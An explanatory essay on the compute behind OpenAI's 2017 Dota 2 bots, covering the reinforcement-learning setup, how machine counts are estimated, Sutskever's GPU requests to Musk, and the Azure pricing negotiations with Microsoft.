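# The compute demands of game-playing AI projects in 2017

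## The games, the learning method and the units of compute

Researchers have tested AI programs on games for decades, including backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997, Atari video games in 2013 and Go in 2016. In 2017 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, was working on Dota 2, a team video game from Valve, aiming to beat its best human players. The work took a great deal of compute, which means the calculation a program uses and, loosely, the machines that do it. In a later account of its dealings with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from the Dota work in 2017 that it would need far more compute than it had first imagined. GeekWire has reported that in June of that year Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia graphics chips for Dota 2 alone.

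To see where such a number could come from, we need to know what the machines would be doing, starting with the game.

### Dota 2, five against five and one against one

Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and the game ends when one side destroys the other's. Each player controls a single hero with its own abilities. Both sides have a constant stream of weak units, called creeps, that no player controls. Heroes collect gold from creeps and use it to grow stronger.

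*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on the finished system, quantifies the difficulty of the game. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. The program acted on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 80 moves in a typical chess game and 150 in Go. At each decision it received about 16,000 values describing the state of play and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, while a chess player has around 35 legal moves. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, so a good player has to guess what the opponents are doing out of sight.

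That is the full game, 5v5. OpenAI began with the 1v1 duel between two heroes, which some tournaments also feature. The duel is much simpler, but the 1v1 bot played it under standard tournament rules with no simplifications for the AI, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). The 5v5 game was restricted: the final system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and a few items were off limits.

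A bot also faces more unexpected play in the 5v5 game than in 1v1. At a public event in August 2017, people played more than 1,000 games against the 1v1 bot, trying to beat it by any means, and a few tricks worked. In one, the player lured dozens of creeps into a chase around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. OpenAI's engineers could hope to fix such weaknesses one at a time. In the team game, however, players routinely go where their opponents don't expect them. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, called 5v5 "one giant exploit" in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017).

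### Learning by playing

The bots learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. At the centre is the policy, a neural network that takes in what the player can observe and puts out a probability for each possible action. Training is a loop:

1. Play. A copy of the game runs. At each time step the policy receives the observation, the program draws an action from the policy's probabilities, and the game carries it out.
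2. Score. The program works out a reward, a number for how well things are going. The 1v1 bot got reward for winning and for simpler things, such as its health and its "last hits" (killing blows on creeps).
3. Adjust. An algorithm, in this case Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely and the others less.
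4. Repeat, with the adjusted policy.

The second step uses simpler rewards because a single win or loss after thousands of decisions gives little information about which decisions mattered. OpenAI (2018) tested this on the duel and reported, in the post announcing its 5v5 bot, that a bot rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly.

The policy played all these games against itself, a method called "self-play". In 5v5 training it played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, which was meant to stop it from settling into a style that works only against its current version. It started from random parameters, and at first the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours they had picked up basic concepts such as farming creeps for gold, and after several days they were using ordinary human strategies.

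Self-play can fix a bot's faults with more machine time, without anyone having to collect examples of them. In August 2017, two days before its big public match, the newest 1v1 bot seemed broken because it took pointless damage in the opening seconds. A semi-professional tester ran in to punish it and lost five times before he found the answer. The bot had learned to bait, which worked on other bots. The team left it playing against itself for three more hours. Its opponents now baited too, so it learned to counter baiting and the fault went away.

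In the same week, a professional known as Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. None of the bot's training games had contained that purchase. This time somebody had to add the item to the list from which the training games drew before more self-play could correct the weakness.

### Why the game has to run

Image recognition, by contrast, starts with existing data. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern boom in the field, trained on 1.2 million photographs that were stored on disk before training started, and it went through them 90 times.

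By August 2017, OpenAI had downloaded 5.8 million recorded Dota games between expert players. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer at the time, spent about a month on a bot that imitated those players. He told Y Combinator that the bot copied what it saw without learning its purpose. For example, it would zigzag as if to block creeps when there were none around. A colleague then used reinforcement learning to teach it what the zigzag was for.

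More fundamentally, recordings of human games fall short because step 3 of the loop requires the results of the current policy's actions, and the recordings contain only the results of human actions. The policy's own old games have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the policy has changed since it played them. Each round of adjustment therefore requires new games, and somebody has to pay for the machines that play them.

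Dota is also slow to simulate. According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the game logic takes milliseconds per frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. At one millisecond per frame, the 80,000 frames of a full game take 80 seconds of processor time, not counting the neural network's computation. Collecting play faster than humans do therefore requires running many games in parallel. At normal speed, 365 games have to run at once to produce one year of play per day.

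OpenAI picked Dota partly because it could be run in bulk. Brockman recalled going down the list of popular games on the streaming site Twitch and passing over the first, League of Legends, because it did not run on Linux and had no programming interface. On rented cloud machines, Dota at first would not start unless it detected a monitor, so the engineers configured the machines to appear to have one. Later they disabled most of the game's calls to the graphics system, which let it run without a graphics chip. The project therefore needed general-purpose processors to run the game and graphics chips to run and train the network, in very different numbers.

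### Operations, chips and servers

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A petaflop/s is a speed of 10<sup>15</sup> such operations per second. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done at that speed in one day, about 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. It relates to the petaflop/s as the kilowatt-hour does to the kilowatt.

A CPU core is one general-purpose processing unit. A GPU, originally a graphics chip, does many arithmetic operations in parallel, which suits neural networks. A server is one machine in a data centre, with CPU cores and often one to eight GPUs. The number of servers can therefore differ a lot from the number of GPUs. For example, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a cluster of 384 servers with 3,072 GPUs in total.

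*AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, describes two ways to estimate the compute used in a training run and applies both to AlexNet. The first counts operations. The network does 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each of which is two operations. The total is then tripled to include the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the dataset gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second method uses hardware speed and training time. Two GPUs, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s and running for five and a half days at a third of their rated speed, give 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two estimates agree more closely than one should usually expect, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

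The "third of their rated speed" is the utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a program achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the shortfall to slow memory, network delays and software overhead. When OpenAI had no better information, it assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses 30% as a fallback. Measured values vary more. The Megatron-LM team got 44% to 52% from its GPUs, depending on the size of the model. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a more recent language model, gives averages of 21% for one stage of training and 8% for another, and adds that low figures are normal when a model has to generate its own output step by step in small batches. Reinforcement learning on a game is somewhat similar, because the policy must choose each move before the game can continue. At 8% utilisation,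 a project would need more than six times as many machines as at 52% to do the same training in the same time.

### From an amount of compute to a number of machines

The link between the two is one formula:

$$\text{machines needed} = \frac{\text{total compute}}{\text{speed per machine} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time allowed}}$$

(*DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods that need little communication between machines, has the same equation solved for the time.)

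A job of 10 petaflop/s-days needs 100 machines to finish in 20 days if each machine is rated at 0.01 petaflop/s and runs at 50% utilisation. Each machine then delivers 0.005 petaflop/s, or 0.1 petaflop/s-days over the 20 days. The rating is a little above the 0.0085 petaflop/s that OpenAI's analysis gives for the K80, an Nvidia GPU of those years. Finishing in 10 days would take 200 machines, or 400 if utilisation were only 25%.

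A team with a tournament in August, or one that wants an experiment's results in two weeks instead of twenty, can need ten times the hardware for the same amount of computation. The number of machines alone therefore doesn't show how large a job was, since a large number may only mean that the team wanted results quickly.

The formula assumes that the work splits perfectly, so that twice the machines finish in half the time. In practice they often take longer. According to OpenAI's analysis, diminishing returns of this kind held back the large training runs of 2014 to 2016. The formula also covers only the neural network's arithmetic. The CPU cores that run the game have to be counted separately, and their number depends on how many games have to run at once.

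### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

- *The compute of one training run* is an amount, in petaflop/s-days, for the process that produced one trained model. For OpenAI Five, the 5v5 bot, Berner and colleagues give 770 ± 50 at the time of its greatest win, counting only the GPUs that adjusted the policy.
- *The compute of a whole project* adds the trial runs, the false starts and the idle time. Researchers have by custom left these out, since the final run is so much easier to measure. They can be substantial. Brockman described the 1v1 project as months of experiments, lasting up to two weeks each, before the team put all its compute into one last big run.
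- *The machines running at one time* are a snapshot. In June 2018 OpenAI gave 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores for its 5v5 training. To turn that into an amount of compute one also needs the chips' speed, their utilisation and the number of days.
- *The machines requested* are a plan, such as Musk's 10,000 servers. A plan can leave room for several experiments side by side, for growth, or for a deadline, and it need not match what anybody later switched on.

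OpenAI Five's final training run is harder than usual to separate from the rest of the project, because Valve kept changing the game and OpenAI kept changing the network. Rather than restart each time, the team carried the trained parameters over into the new version, a procedure it called surgery. The total of 770 petaflop/s-days therefore includes work that another project would have discarded as an abandoned run, but excludes anything before the last fresh start. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

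### The project's dates

Ratings in this outline are in MMR, the game's own scale. In 2017, 15% of players were rated below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

- November 2016: OpenAI chooses Dota 2. Work starts in late December.
- 1 March 2017: first reinforcement-learning results, in a simplified setting where one hero learns to attack another while keeping out of its reach.
- June 2017: the 1v1 bot beats a tester rated 1,500 early in the month, and by the 30th is winning most games against one rated 3,000. Musk's request to Microsoft dates from this month.
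- 8 July 2017: first, narrow win over a semi-professional rated 7,500.
- 11 August 2017: the bot beats Dendi, a former world champion, at 1v1 on the main stage of The International, Valve's annual championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published the same day, names a team of five bots as the next step.
- 25 June 2018: OpenAI announces OpenAI Five, which has begun to beat amateur teams at 5v5. The training run behind the final version starts on 30 June.
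- August 2018: OpenAI Five loses to professionals at The International.
- 13 April 2019: OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The main change since the defeats, according to OpenAI (2019), was eight times more training compute.

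## Why OpenAI's researchers said they needed bigger clusters

On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, emailed Musk the first of a planned series of regular updates. The 1v1 bot had just beaten a tester from the bottom 15% of players. Sutskever put compute at the top of the update, ahead of Dota and robotics, and asked for ten times more GPUs within one or two months. On 12 July he sent a longer email that included a price. OpenAI published both emails in December 2024, while Musk was suing it.

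### The argument

In June Sutskever reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory can use compute to run one big experiment quickly, or to run many experiments side by side.
2. About 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly.
3. Until recently a large cluster (many servers wired together) helped only with running many. An academic laboratory could therefore compete with Google.
4. Now hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of CPUs can work on one experiment, a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle in similar time. The smallest cluster that lets a laboratory compete has grown ten- to a hundredfold.
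5. Every Dota experiment already takes more than 1,000 CPU cores, and that is for the small 1v1 game with extremely small networks. OpenAI will run fewer experiments on 5v5, but each will be at least ten times larger.
6. OpenAI therefore needs ten times as many GPUs. It has enough CPUs.

In July, Sutskever added that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that researchers struggle to keep a longer experiment in their heads and improve on it, and that they use a bigger model if training takes less time. On this view, hardware limits what anyone can discover because it limits how large a model can be trained in about a week. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

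The argument for bigger clusters depends heavily on the assumption that an experiment's running time is fixed at about ten days. Under that assumption, an experiment ten times larger needs ten times as many machines.

### 5,000 GPUs for $12 million

The July request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in capital spending and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. For 4,400 new GPUs, $12 million comes to about $2,700 each, or $2,400 if OpenAI meant to replace the old 600 as well. Sutskever didn't name a chip or say whether the $12 million included servers and networking. The running costs come to $1,000–1,200 per GPU per year, or 11 to 14 cents an hour.

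Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's computing had cost roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The request was a bit more than half of that year's bill, which is a lot for a laboratory of 55 people but in line with its existing spending. At eight GPUs per server, the 5,000 GPUs would have fitted into 625 servers, far fewer than the 10,000 servers Musk had asked Microsoft for.

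Neither email includes a calculation that gets from Dota to 5,000 GPUs. One possible calculation starts with the 1v1 bot that played in August, which used 256 GPUs. A 5v5 experiment was predicted to need ten times as many, or 2,560, so 5,000 would have been nearly enough to run two at once. But the July email also includes estimates that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI may have chosen the target as much to keep up with these competitors as to run any particular experiment.

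Competition also explains why OpenAI was in a hurry to buy chips. Sutskever expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. If he was right, 500 chips bought in July 2018 would match 5,000 bought in July 2017, so waiting a year would save most of the money. He didn't want to wait because he thought OpenAI had to have the best results in the field every year.

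Musk needed little persuading. The morning after the June update, he replied that OpenAI should work out the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint. On 13 July, after meeting Musk, Brockman reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about the GPUs.

### One big experiment or many

Sutskever gave no basis for the 95%, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it. He probably meant "nearly all".

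Others on the project partly agreed. Sidor told Y Combinator that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve results. He estimated that machine-learning science, as opposed to engineering, had taken perhaps a few person-weeks.

The bot's history is more mixed, because two of its improvements came from changes to its training rather than from bigger hardware. In March 2017 an early version beat other bots but struggled against people. OpenAI says the team then randomly varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, which forced the bot to try more strategies, and it began to beat people. When a tester later kept beating the 1v1 bot, the team added more of the same randomisation and the bot started to win.

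The team also tracked its best bot on a wall chart using TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results much like the Elo rating in chess. In the 2017 interview Brockman said that some of the gains came from running the same experiment for longer, but many came from trying a new idea, adding a feature or removing a part that turned out to be unnecessary. He had first set dates for beating particular players, but that failed, and the team switched to listing what it would try by the following week. Researchers also liked to keep an old experiment running next to a new one to compare the two. All of this involved running many experiments, to which Sutskever had attributed a twentieth of progress.

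According to OpenAI, in the week of The International in August, an update to the bot's creep-blocking routine raised its TrueSkill by one point, and further training before the next day's match raised it by two. That is a ratio of two to one in favour of more compute, far below nineteen to one, but a few days at the end of a project can't establish the ratio for the whole project.

A more plausible version of the premise is that speed also helps with trying ideas. A team that gets its answer in one day instead of ten can try ten ideas in a row, each building on the last, which it can't do by running ten experiments side by side. If this is what Sutskever meant, much of the evidence about tweaks and new features is compatible with his view, and the disagreement is only about how big the experiments had to be.

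### Joining hundreds of GPUs

The claim that large clusters had only just become useful for a single experiment is better supported. When several GPUs train one network, each calculates an adjustment from its own share of the data, and the system averages the results. Adding GPUs means either giving each one a smaller share, which wastes much of its capacity, or averaging over more data at every step. Sidor said that researchers had long believed they needed small batches of data on each device, and that engineers had even written low-level GPU code to make small batches efficient. Then a team at Facebook returned to the basic problem of image classification and found that much larger batches worked once the bugs were fixed.

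In July, Sutskever cited the same result, a near-linear speedup on up to 256 GPUs, and noted that it required a specially configured cluster with very fast connections between the machines. OpenAI later analyzed training compute and concluded that diminishing returns had held back large runs from 2014 to 2016, which is consistent with his timeline.

In June he reported that adding more distributed compute improved performance in Dota. In July he wrote that every additional day of training made the bot stronger and harder to exploit. This held in August, when the bot that beat Dendi on the 11th won 60% of its games against the previous day's bot.

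Sutskever's other example fits the argument less well. He wrote that earlier in 2017 Google had used a hundred times the usual compute to optimise the architecture of an image classifier, work that normally takes up researchers' time. Such a search trains and compares many candidate networks, so the large cluster was running many experiments. Sutskever evidently found the result impressive.

### Ten times larger

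OpenAI later published the size of both its 1v1 bot and OpenAI Five, so we can check whether each 5v5 experiment would be at least ten times larger. The comparison here uses the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five, which had begun to beat amateur teams.

| | 1v1 bot | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 60,000 | 128,000 | 2.1 |
| GPUs | 256 (K80) | 256 (P100, a newer chip) | 1 |
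| Game time played per day | about 300 years | about 180 years | 0.6 |
| The same, counting each hero | about 300 years | about 900 years | 3 |
| Size of one observation | 3.3 kB | 36.8 kB | 11 |

Only the observation had grown tenfold. The number of GPUs had not grown at all, although each P100 did more work than a K80.

Berner and colleagues report that the final system used up to 1,536 GPUs for adjusting the policy alone, six times as many as in June 2018, and trained for 180 days, about thirteen times the length of a long 1v1 experiment. The main layer of the network had grown from 1,024 units to 4,096. The figure of "at least ten times" was therefore right, and probably cautious, for beating world champions, but it was too high for beating amateurs at 5v5, at least when measured from the finished 1v1 bot.

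The 1v1 experiments grew quickly after June 2017. In an update that month, Sutskever gave the number of cores per experiment as 1,000 or more in one line and as thousands in another. Two months later the figure was 60,000. He had predicted that winning even the 1v1 game would take more compute, but nothing in the update suggests an increase of that size.

This makes his distinction between CPUs and GPUs look strange. He wrote that OpenAI had enough CPUs and that without ten times more GPUs it could not accomplish its projects "even in theory". The number of CPU cores then grew, while 256 GPUs were enough for the 1v1 bot and, a year later, for beating amateurs at 5v5. In number, the 600 GPUs that OpenAI already had in July 2017 would have covered both experiments. By "enough CPUs" he may have meant that OpenAI could rent as many as it liked, and it did run the 60,000 cores on Microsoft's cloud.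 The GPUs also had to serve the whole laboratory, including a robot hand that was learning to solve a Rubik's cube, but for Dota alone the shortage was less urgent than he made it sound.

The 1v1 bot's use of 60,000 cores also doesn't show that it needed them. OpenAI trained another bot with a reward only for winning or losing, using 4,500 cores and 16 K80 GPUs, about a thirteenth of the cores and a sixteenth of the GPUs. That bot learned about ten times more slowly but still reached a TrueSkill of 70, the level of semi-professionals, compared with 90 for the best 1v1 bot, which beat Dendi.

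### Seven to ten days

Sutskever presented his rule about training time as historical fact but gave no examples. AlexNet trained for five and a half days, which is close to what the rule specifies. The Dota experiments of 2017 ran for up to two weeks, which is somewhat longer.

The rule would hold even if training time had nothing to do with breakthroughs because, as Sutskever himself said, researchers use a bigger model when an experiment finishes early. If everyone sizes their models to train for about a week, both breakthroughs and failures will take about a week. We could learn something from the pattern only if we knew how often week-long runs succeed compared with runs of a day or a month, and he offered no such comparison. He did call the rule "a statement about human psychology more than about AI". That seems right to me, and the habit seems sensible, since people do lose track of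 slow experiments.

OpenAI Five broke the rule by a wide margin. Its training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Actual training took up 180 days of that period, and the rest went to restarts and returns to earlier versions.

Under the rule, the run's 770 petaflop/s-days would have had to fit into ten days, which means sustaining 77 petaflop/s. A K80 running at a third of its rated speed delivers about 0.0028 petaflop/s, so even if the work split perfectly, the job would take some 27,000 of them, a larger cluster than Facebook's. Over 180 days, it would take about 1,500, which OpenAI could hope to afford.

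It seems that a training run can be long as long as researchers can quickly see the effect of each change they try. OpenAI's Dota team could tolerate a ten-month run because it did not have to wait ten months to learn anything. It changed the network or the game mid-run more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, using "surgery", a method that carried trained parameters over to a new version. The team had improvised this method during the week of The International in 2017. Brockman said that their infrastructure was built for starting an experiment from scratch and looking at it two weeks later, and they no longer had two weeks. By April 2019, they could move OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG.

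Long runs still had roughly the drawback Sutskever feared. Berner and colleagues write that the size and cost of each experiment made it impractical to investigate every detail of the system. They kept many choices, including some large ones, that they had made for historical reasons or after a preliminary test.

### From sixteen cores

Brockman has since given a simpler account of how the team came to believe in scale. Testifying in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said that Jakub Pachocki, one of the project's lead researchers, had trained the first Dota bot on 16 CPU cores. The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026) quotes him as saying that every week after that, they had twice the cores and the bot got twice as good. When he told the story on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, he said it "felt like" a doubling every week. He said he and his colleagues kept wondering where the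 gains would stop, but the gains never did.

Growing from 16 cores to 60,000 is a 3,750-fold increase, or almost twelve doublings. If the first bot dates from around 1 March 2017, when OpenAI had its first reinforcement-learning results, those doublings took 23 weeks, or about two weeks each. Doubling every week over that period would have led to 134 million cores.

"Twice as good" is harder to measure. The TrueSkill curve that OpenAI published in August 2017 rises in a nearly straight line, which OpenAI took to mean that the bot was improving exponentially. If the number of cores doubled at a steady pace over the same months, each doubling coincided with about the same gain in rating points. But OpenAI credited new features and better algorithms as well as the larger scale, so the curve can't show how much of the gain came from the cores. Separating the causes requires experiments that change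 only the number of machines, and OpenAI later ran some.

Brockman's account from November 2017, which includes new ideas and removed components, is also more complicated than the one he gave in court. The later version isn't necessarily false. People tend to remember the cause that turned out to matter most, and by 2026 it was well known what more compute had done for language models. Jonathan Raiman, another member of the team, gave much the same account in Synced (2018). He recalled that after the 1v1 bot's early successes, people began saying that the same algorithm might one day play the full game if they could put enough computers together.

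### Letters to a funder

Sutskever's emails of June and July are good evidence of what he asked for and when, and of what he believed, or at least wanted Musk to believe. They are much weaker evidence that the need was real, because he was writing to the person who paid for the machines and had a strong reason to describe the shortage as severe. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that autumn that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash contributions.

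OpenAI had its own reasons for publishing the emails. Musk's lawsuit attacked its move away from being a pure non-profit, and OpenAI answered that research in 2017 had shown it would need billions of dollars for compute, more than donations could raise. Emails about an urgent lack of GPUs support that argument. OpenAI chose which emails to post and redacted parts of them. Others came out through the court case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two sets. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict did not depend on how many GPUs a Dota bot needs.

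The tone of the emails is also an unreliable guide to whether their predictions were accurate. In June Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would solve the 1v1 game in one month, but it took two. In July he promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers were still working on that problem years later.

Some evidence suggests he was sincere about compute. In February 2016 he had told the same funder that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce those ideas, and that massive clusters were "very worth getting" but played a less important role. That would have been a strange thing to write if he simply wanted hardware. He changed his mind over the next sixteen months, probably because of the Dota results. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that when it started the project, it expected a game this long to require fundamental advances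 in algorithms, but that scaling up the existing ones had worked instead.

On 6 November 2017, however, less than four months after the request for 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI would need $150 million at the very most for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Musk's lawyers quoted from the notes in court, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Perhaps OpenAI had got the machines it wanted by November. But it was already short of people in July. In the same email, a line below the request for GPUs, Sutskever asked to grow the staff from 55 to 80 by January, because OpenAI was now held back by the number of smart people trying out ideas.

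## The request for 10,000 servers and its price

While Sutskever was asking Musk for money to buy GPUs, OpenAI was renting machines from cloud companies at a small fraction of the advertised price. OpenAI's co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, did some of the negotiating themselves. Musk's lawsuit made public their emails and those that Microsoft's executives sent each other about how to reply, which show both sides of the Dota negotiation.

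### The 2016 Azure deal

OpenAI started on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. When OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015 with AWS among its donors, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. By August 2016 Microsoft was trying to win OpenAI over. According to an internal slide deck from that month, found by GeekWire, OpenAI's deal with Amazon gave it $50 million worth of computing for $10 million and was due for renewal in September. Microsoft was about to launch GPUs on its own platform, Azure, and hoped that a well-known laboratory would give the launch a "halo effect".

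Microsoft's term sheet of September 2016, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, offered OpenAI compute with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. OpenAI would get access to new clusters of K80 GPUs from the end of that year. In return, it would try several Microsoft products and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk replied that this made him feel nauseous. Altman told him that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that clause, and four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported a version that had no promotional duties and that either side could end at any time. In November, OpenAI (2016) announced that Azure would be its primary cloud platform.

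Some documents put the deal at $50 million instead of $60 million, mainly because providing $60 million of compute for $10 million amounts to a gift of $50 million. In August, Altman had told Musk about a "$50 million compute donation". Teller's email, in which Microsoft was willing to go ahead "for a full $50m", probably refers to the same gift. In an earlier report, GeekWire interpreted the email to mean that OpenAI would pay $50 million. That is very unlikely, because OpenAI's total revenue in 2016 was around $13 million, according to the tax return described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), and a Microsoft executive wrote a year later that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million.

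The hourly prices don't quite match the term sheet, though. Azure's list price was $1.15 per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour) and OpenAI paid $0.24, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. If $10 million had bought $60 million of GPU time, OpenAI would have paid $0.19 per GPU-hour. If it had bought $50 million, the price would have been $0.23, which is much closer. The final contract may have been smaller than the term sheet, or the discount may have been deeper on other things OpenAI rented, such as CPU cores, since the term sheet covers compute "including GPU".

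The deal was large for a laboratory of about 50 people. At 24 cents per GPU-hour, $10 million pays for about 42 million hours, enough to run nearly 1,600 GPUs continuously for three years.

### Ten thousand servers

In June 2017, while the 1v1 bot was still playing against amateurs, Musk spoke to Nadella. He then emailed colleagues at OpenAI that Nadella would discuss the idea with his cloud team and that there was "a good chance they will do it". He thought Microsoft would see an opportunity to promote Azure against other clouds. GeekWire quotes these lines but paraphrases the request for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs.

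We can't work out a price from GeekWire's account alone because it doesn't include the number of GPUs per server or the length of the rental. The table below uses the prices from the 2016 deal and assumes that every GPU runs all year.

| GPUs per server | GPUs in 10,000 servers | One year at list price ($1.15) | One year at OpenAI's price ($0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $101 million | $21 million |
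| 4 | 40,000 | $403 million | $84 million |
| 8 | 80,000 | $806 million | $168 million |

Musk's request came to 10,000 GPUs if each server had one, twice the 5,000 that Sutskever wanted a month later for the whole laboratory. With eight per server, it came to 80,000, nearly as many as Sutskever thought Google Brain had. The prices in the table are probably too low, because the 2016 term sheet was for K80s and Musk wanted newer chips.

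Ten thousand is a round number, and Musk was unlikely to give a hardware specification in a conversation with a chief executive. He may only have meant that OpenAI needed a lot more than it had.

### The $300 million proposal

On 11 August 2017 the bot beat Dendi, and Nadella emailed his congratulations. Musk replied that he would make sure people knew about Microsoft's help. The next day he thanked Microsoft on Twitter for the use of Azure and wrote that the work had required "massive processing power", as MSPoweruser's *Elon Musk just made Microsoft Azure 100% cooler by association* (2017) reported.

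Altman replied to Nadella by proposing a joint team for the 5v5 game, which he expected to need "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices". He said OpenAI could find some of the money, "but not that much". PC Gamer dates his email to a few weeks after the match, while Warren (2026), in *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure*, dates it to only days after. Warren is probably closer, since Microsoft's executives were already working out the cost in August.

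At $1.15 per GPU-hour, $300 million buys about 261 million GPU-hours, or some 30,000 GPUs for a year. OpenAI Five later used at most 1,536 GPUs to adjust its policy. The $300 million was about nine times OpenAI's 2017 revenue, which was around $33 million according to its tax return.

The published extracts from Altman's email contain no calculation, but at least two quite different plans would have cost about that much:

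- *Musk's servers for three years.* Ten thousand servers with one GPU each cost $302 million over three years at list price. The 2016 deal also ran for three years, so Altman may simply have put a price on the June request.
- *The 1v1 experiment, ten times larger, for one year.* Sutskever's factor of ten turns the 1v1 bot's machines into 2,560 GPUs and 600,000 CPU cores. A year of the GPUs costs $26 million. If a CPU core costs five cents an hour, an assumed price, a year of the cores costs another $263 million. The total is $289 million.

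Nearly all the money in the first plan is for GPUs, while about nine-tenths in the second is for CPU cores to run the game, so 30,000 can't be taken as the number of GPUs Altman thought 5v5 needed.

### What it would have cost Microsoft

Nadella forwarded Altman's email to several executives, saying they had "been on this road before". One of them, Brett Tanzer, replied that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the 2016 deal over its three years, and that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half that time. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had absorbed a $15 million loss.

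Jason Zander, who ran Azure, had his team work out the cost of the new proposal. He reported a loss of about $150 million, which "frankly makes it a non-starter". The number was missing from the copy of the email GeekWire saw before the trial, but PC Gamer quoted it from a later release.

The two estimates are consistent. If Microsoft received $10 million in 2016 and still expected to lose $15 million, supplying the compute must have cost it about $25 million. That is 42 cents per dollar of list price if the deal covered $60 million of compute, and 50 cents if it covered $50 million. At those rates, $300 million of compute would cost Microsoft $125–150 million to supply. Zander's loss figure is therefore about what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI paid very little, as Altman had more or less told Nadella it would.

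So the resources Altman was asking for were worth perhaps half the headline figure, which brings his proposal closer to what his colleagues were planning. In late August, Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, that they hoped to raise well over $100 million for a new for-profit company, because the data centre alone might cost that much. But that data centre was for all of OpenAI's work, whereas Altman's proposal was for Dota.

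Zander was willing to go ahead if the deal broke even or lost little enough to count as marketing, but he would not "take a complete bath". Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that, for the full proposal, he required more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently in some other way. To recover $150 million from $500 million of sales, Microsoft would have to keep 30 cents of every dollar.

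Tanzer was to tell Altman that the numbers were "huge even for Microsoft". Several months later Altman came back with a smaller proposal. OpenAI would form a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and share its technology and intellectual property, which he hoped would bring reinforcement learning into Microsoft's gaming platform. In exchange, Microsoft would give the Dota research an additional $35–50 million of Azure credits, enough to pay for 3,500 to 5,000 GPUs for a year at list price. The Xbox team was interested in working together but would not cover the credits.

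### The argument inside Microsoft

The smaller proposal led to a longer discussion among Microsoft's senior executives in January 2018, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*.

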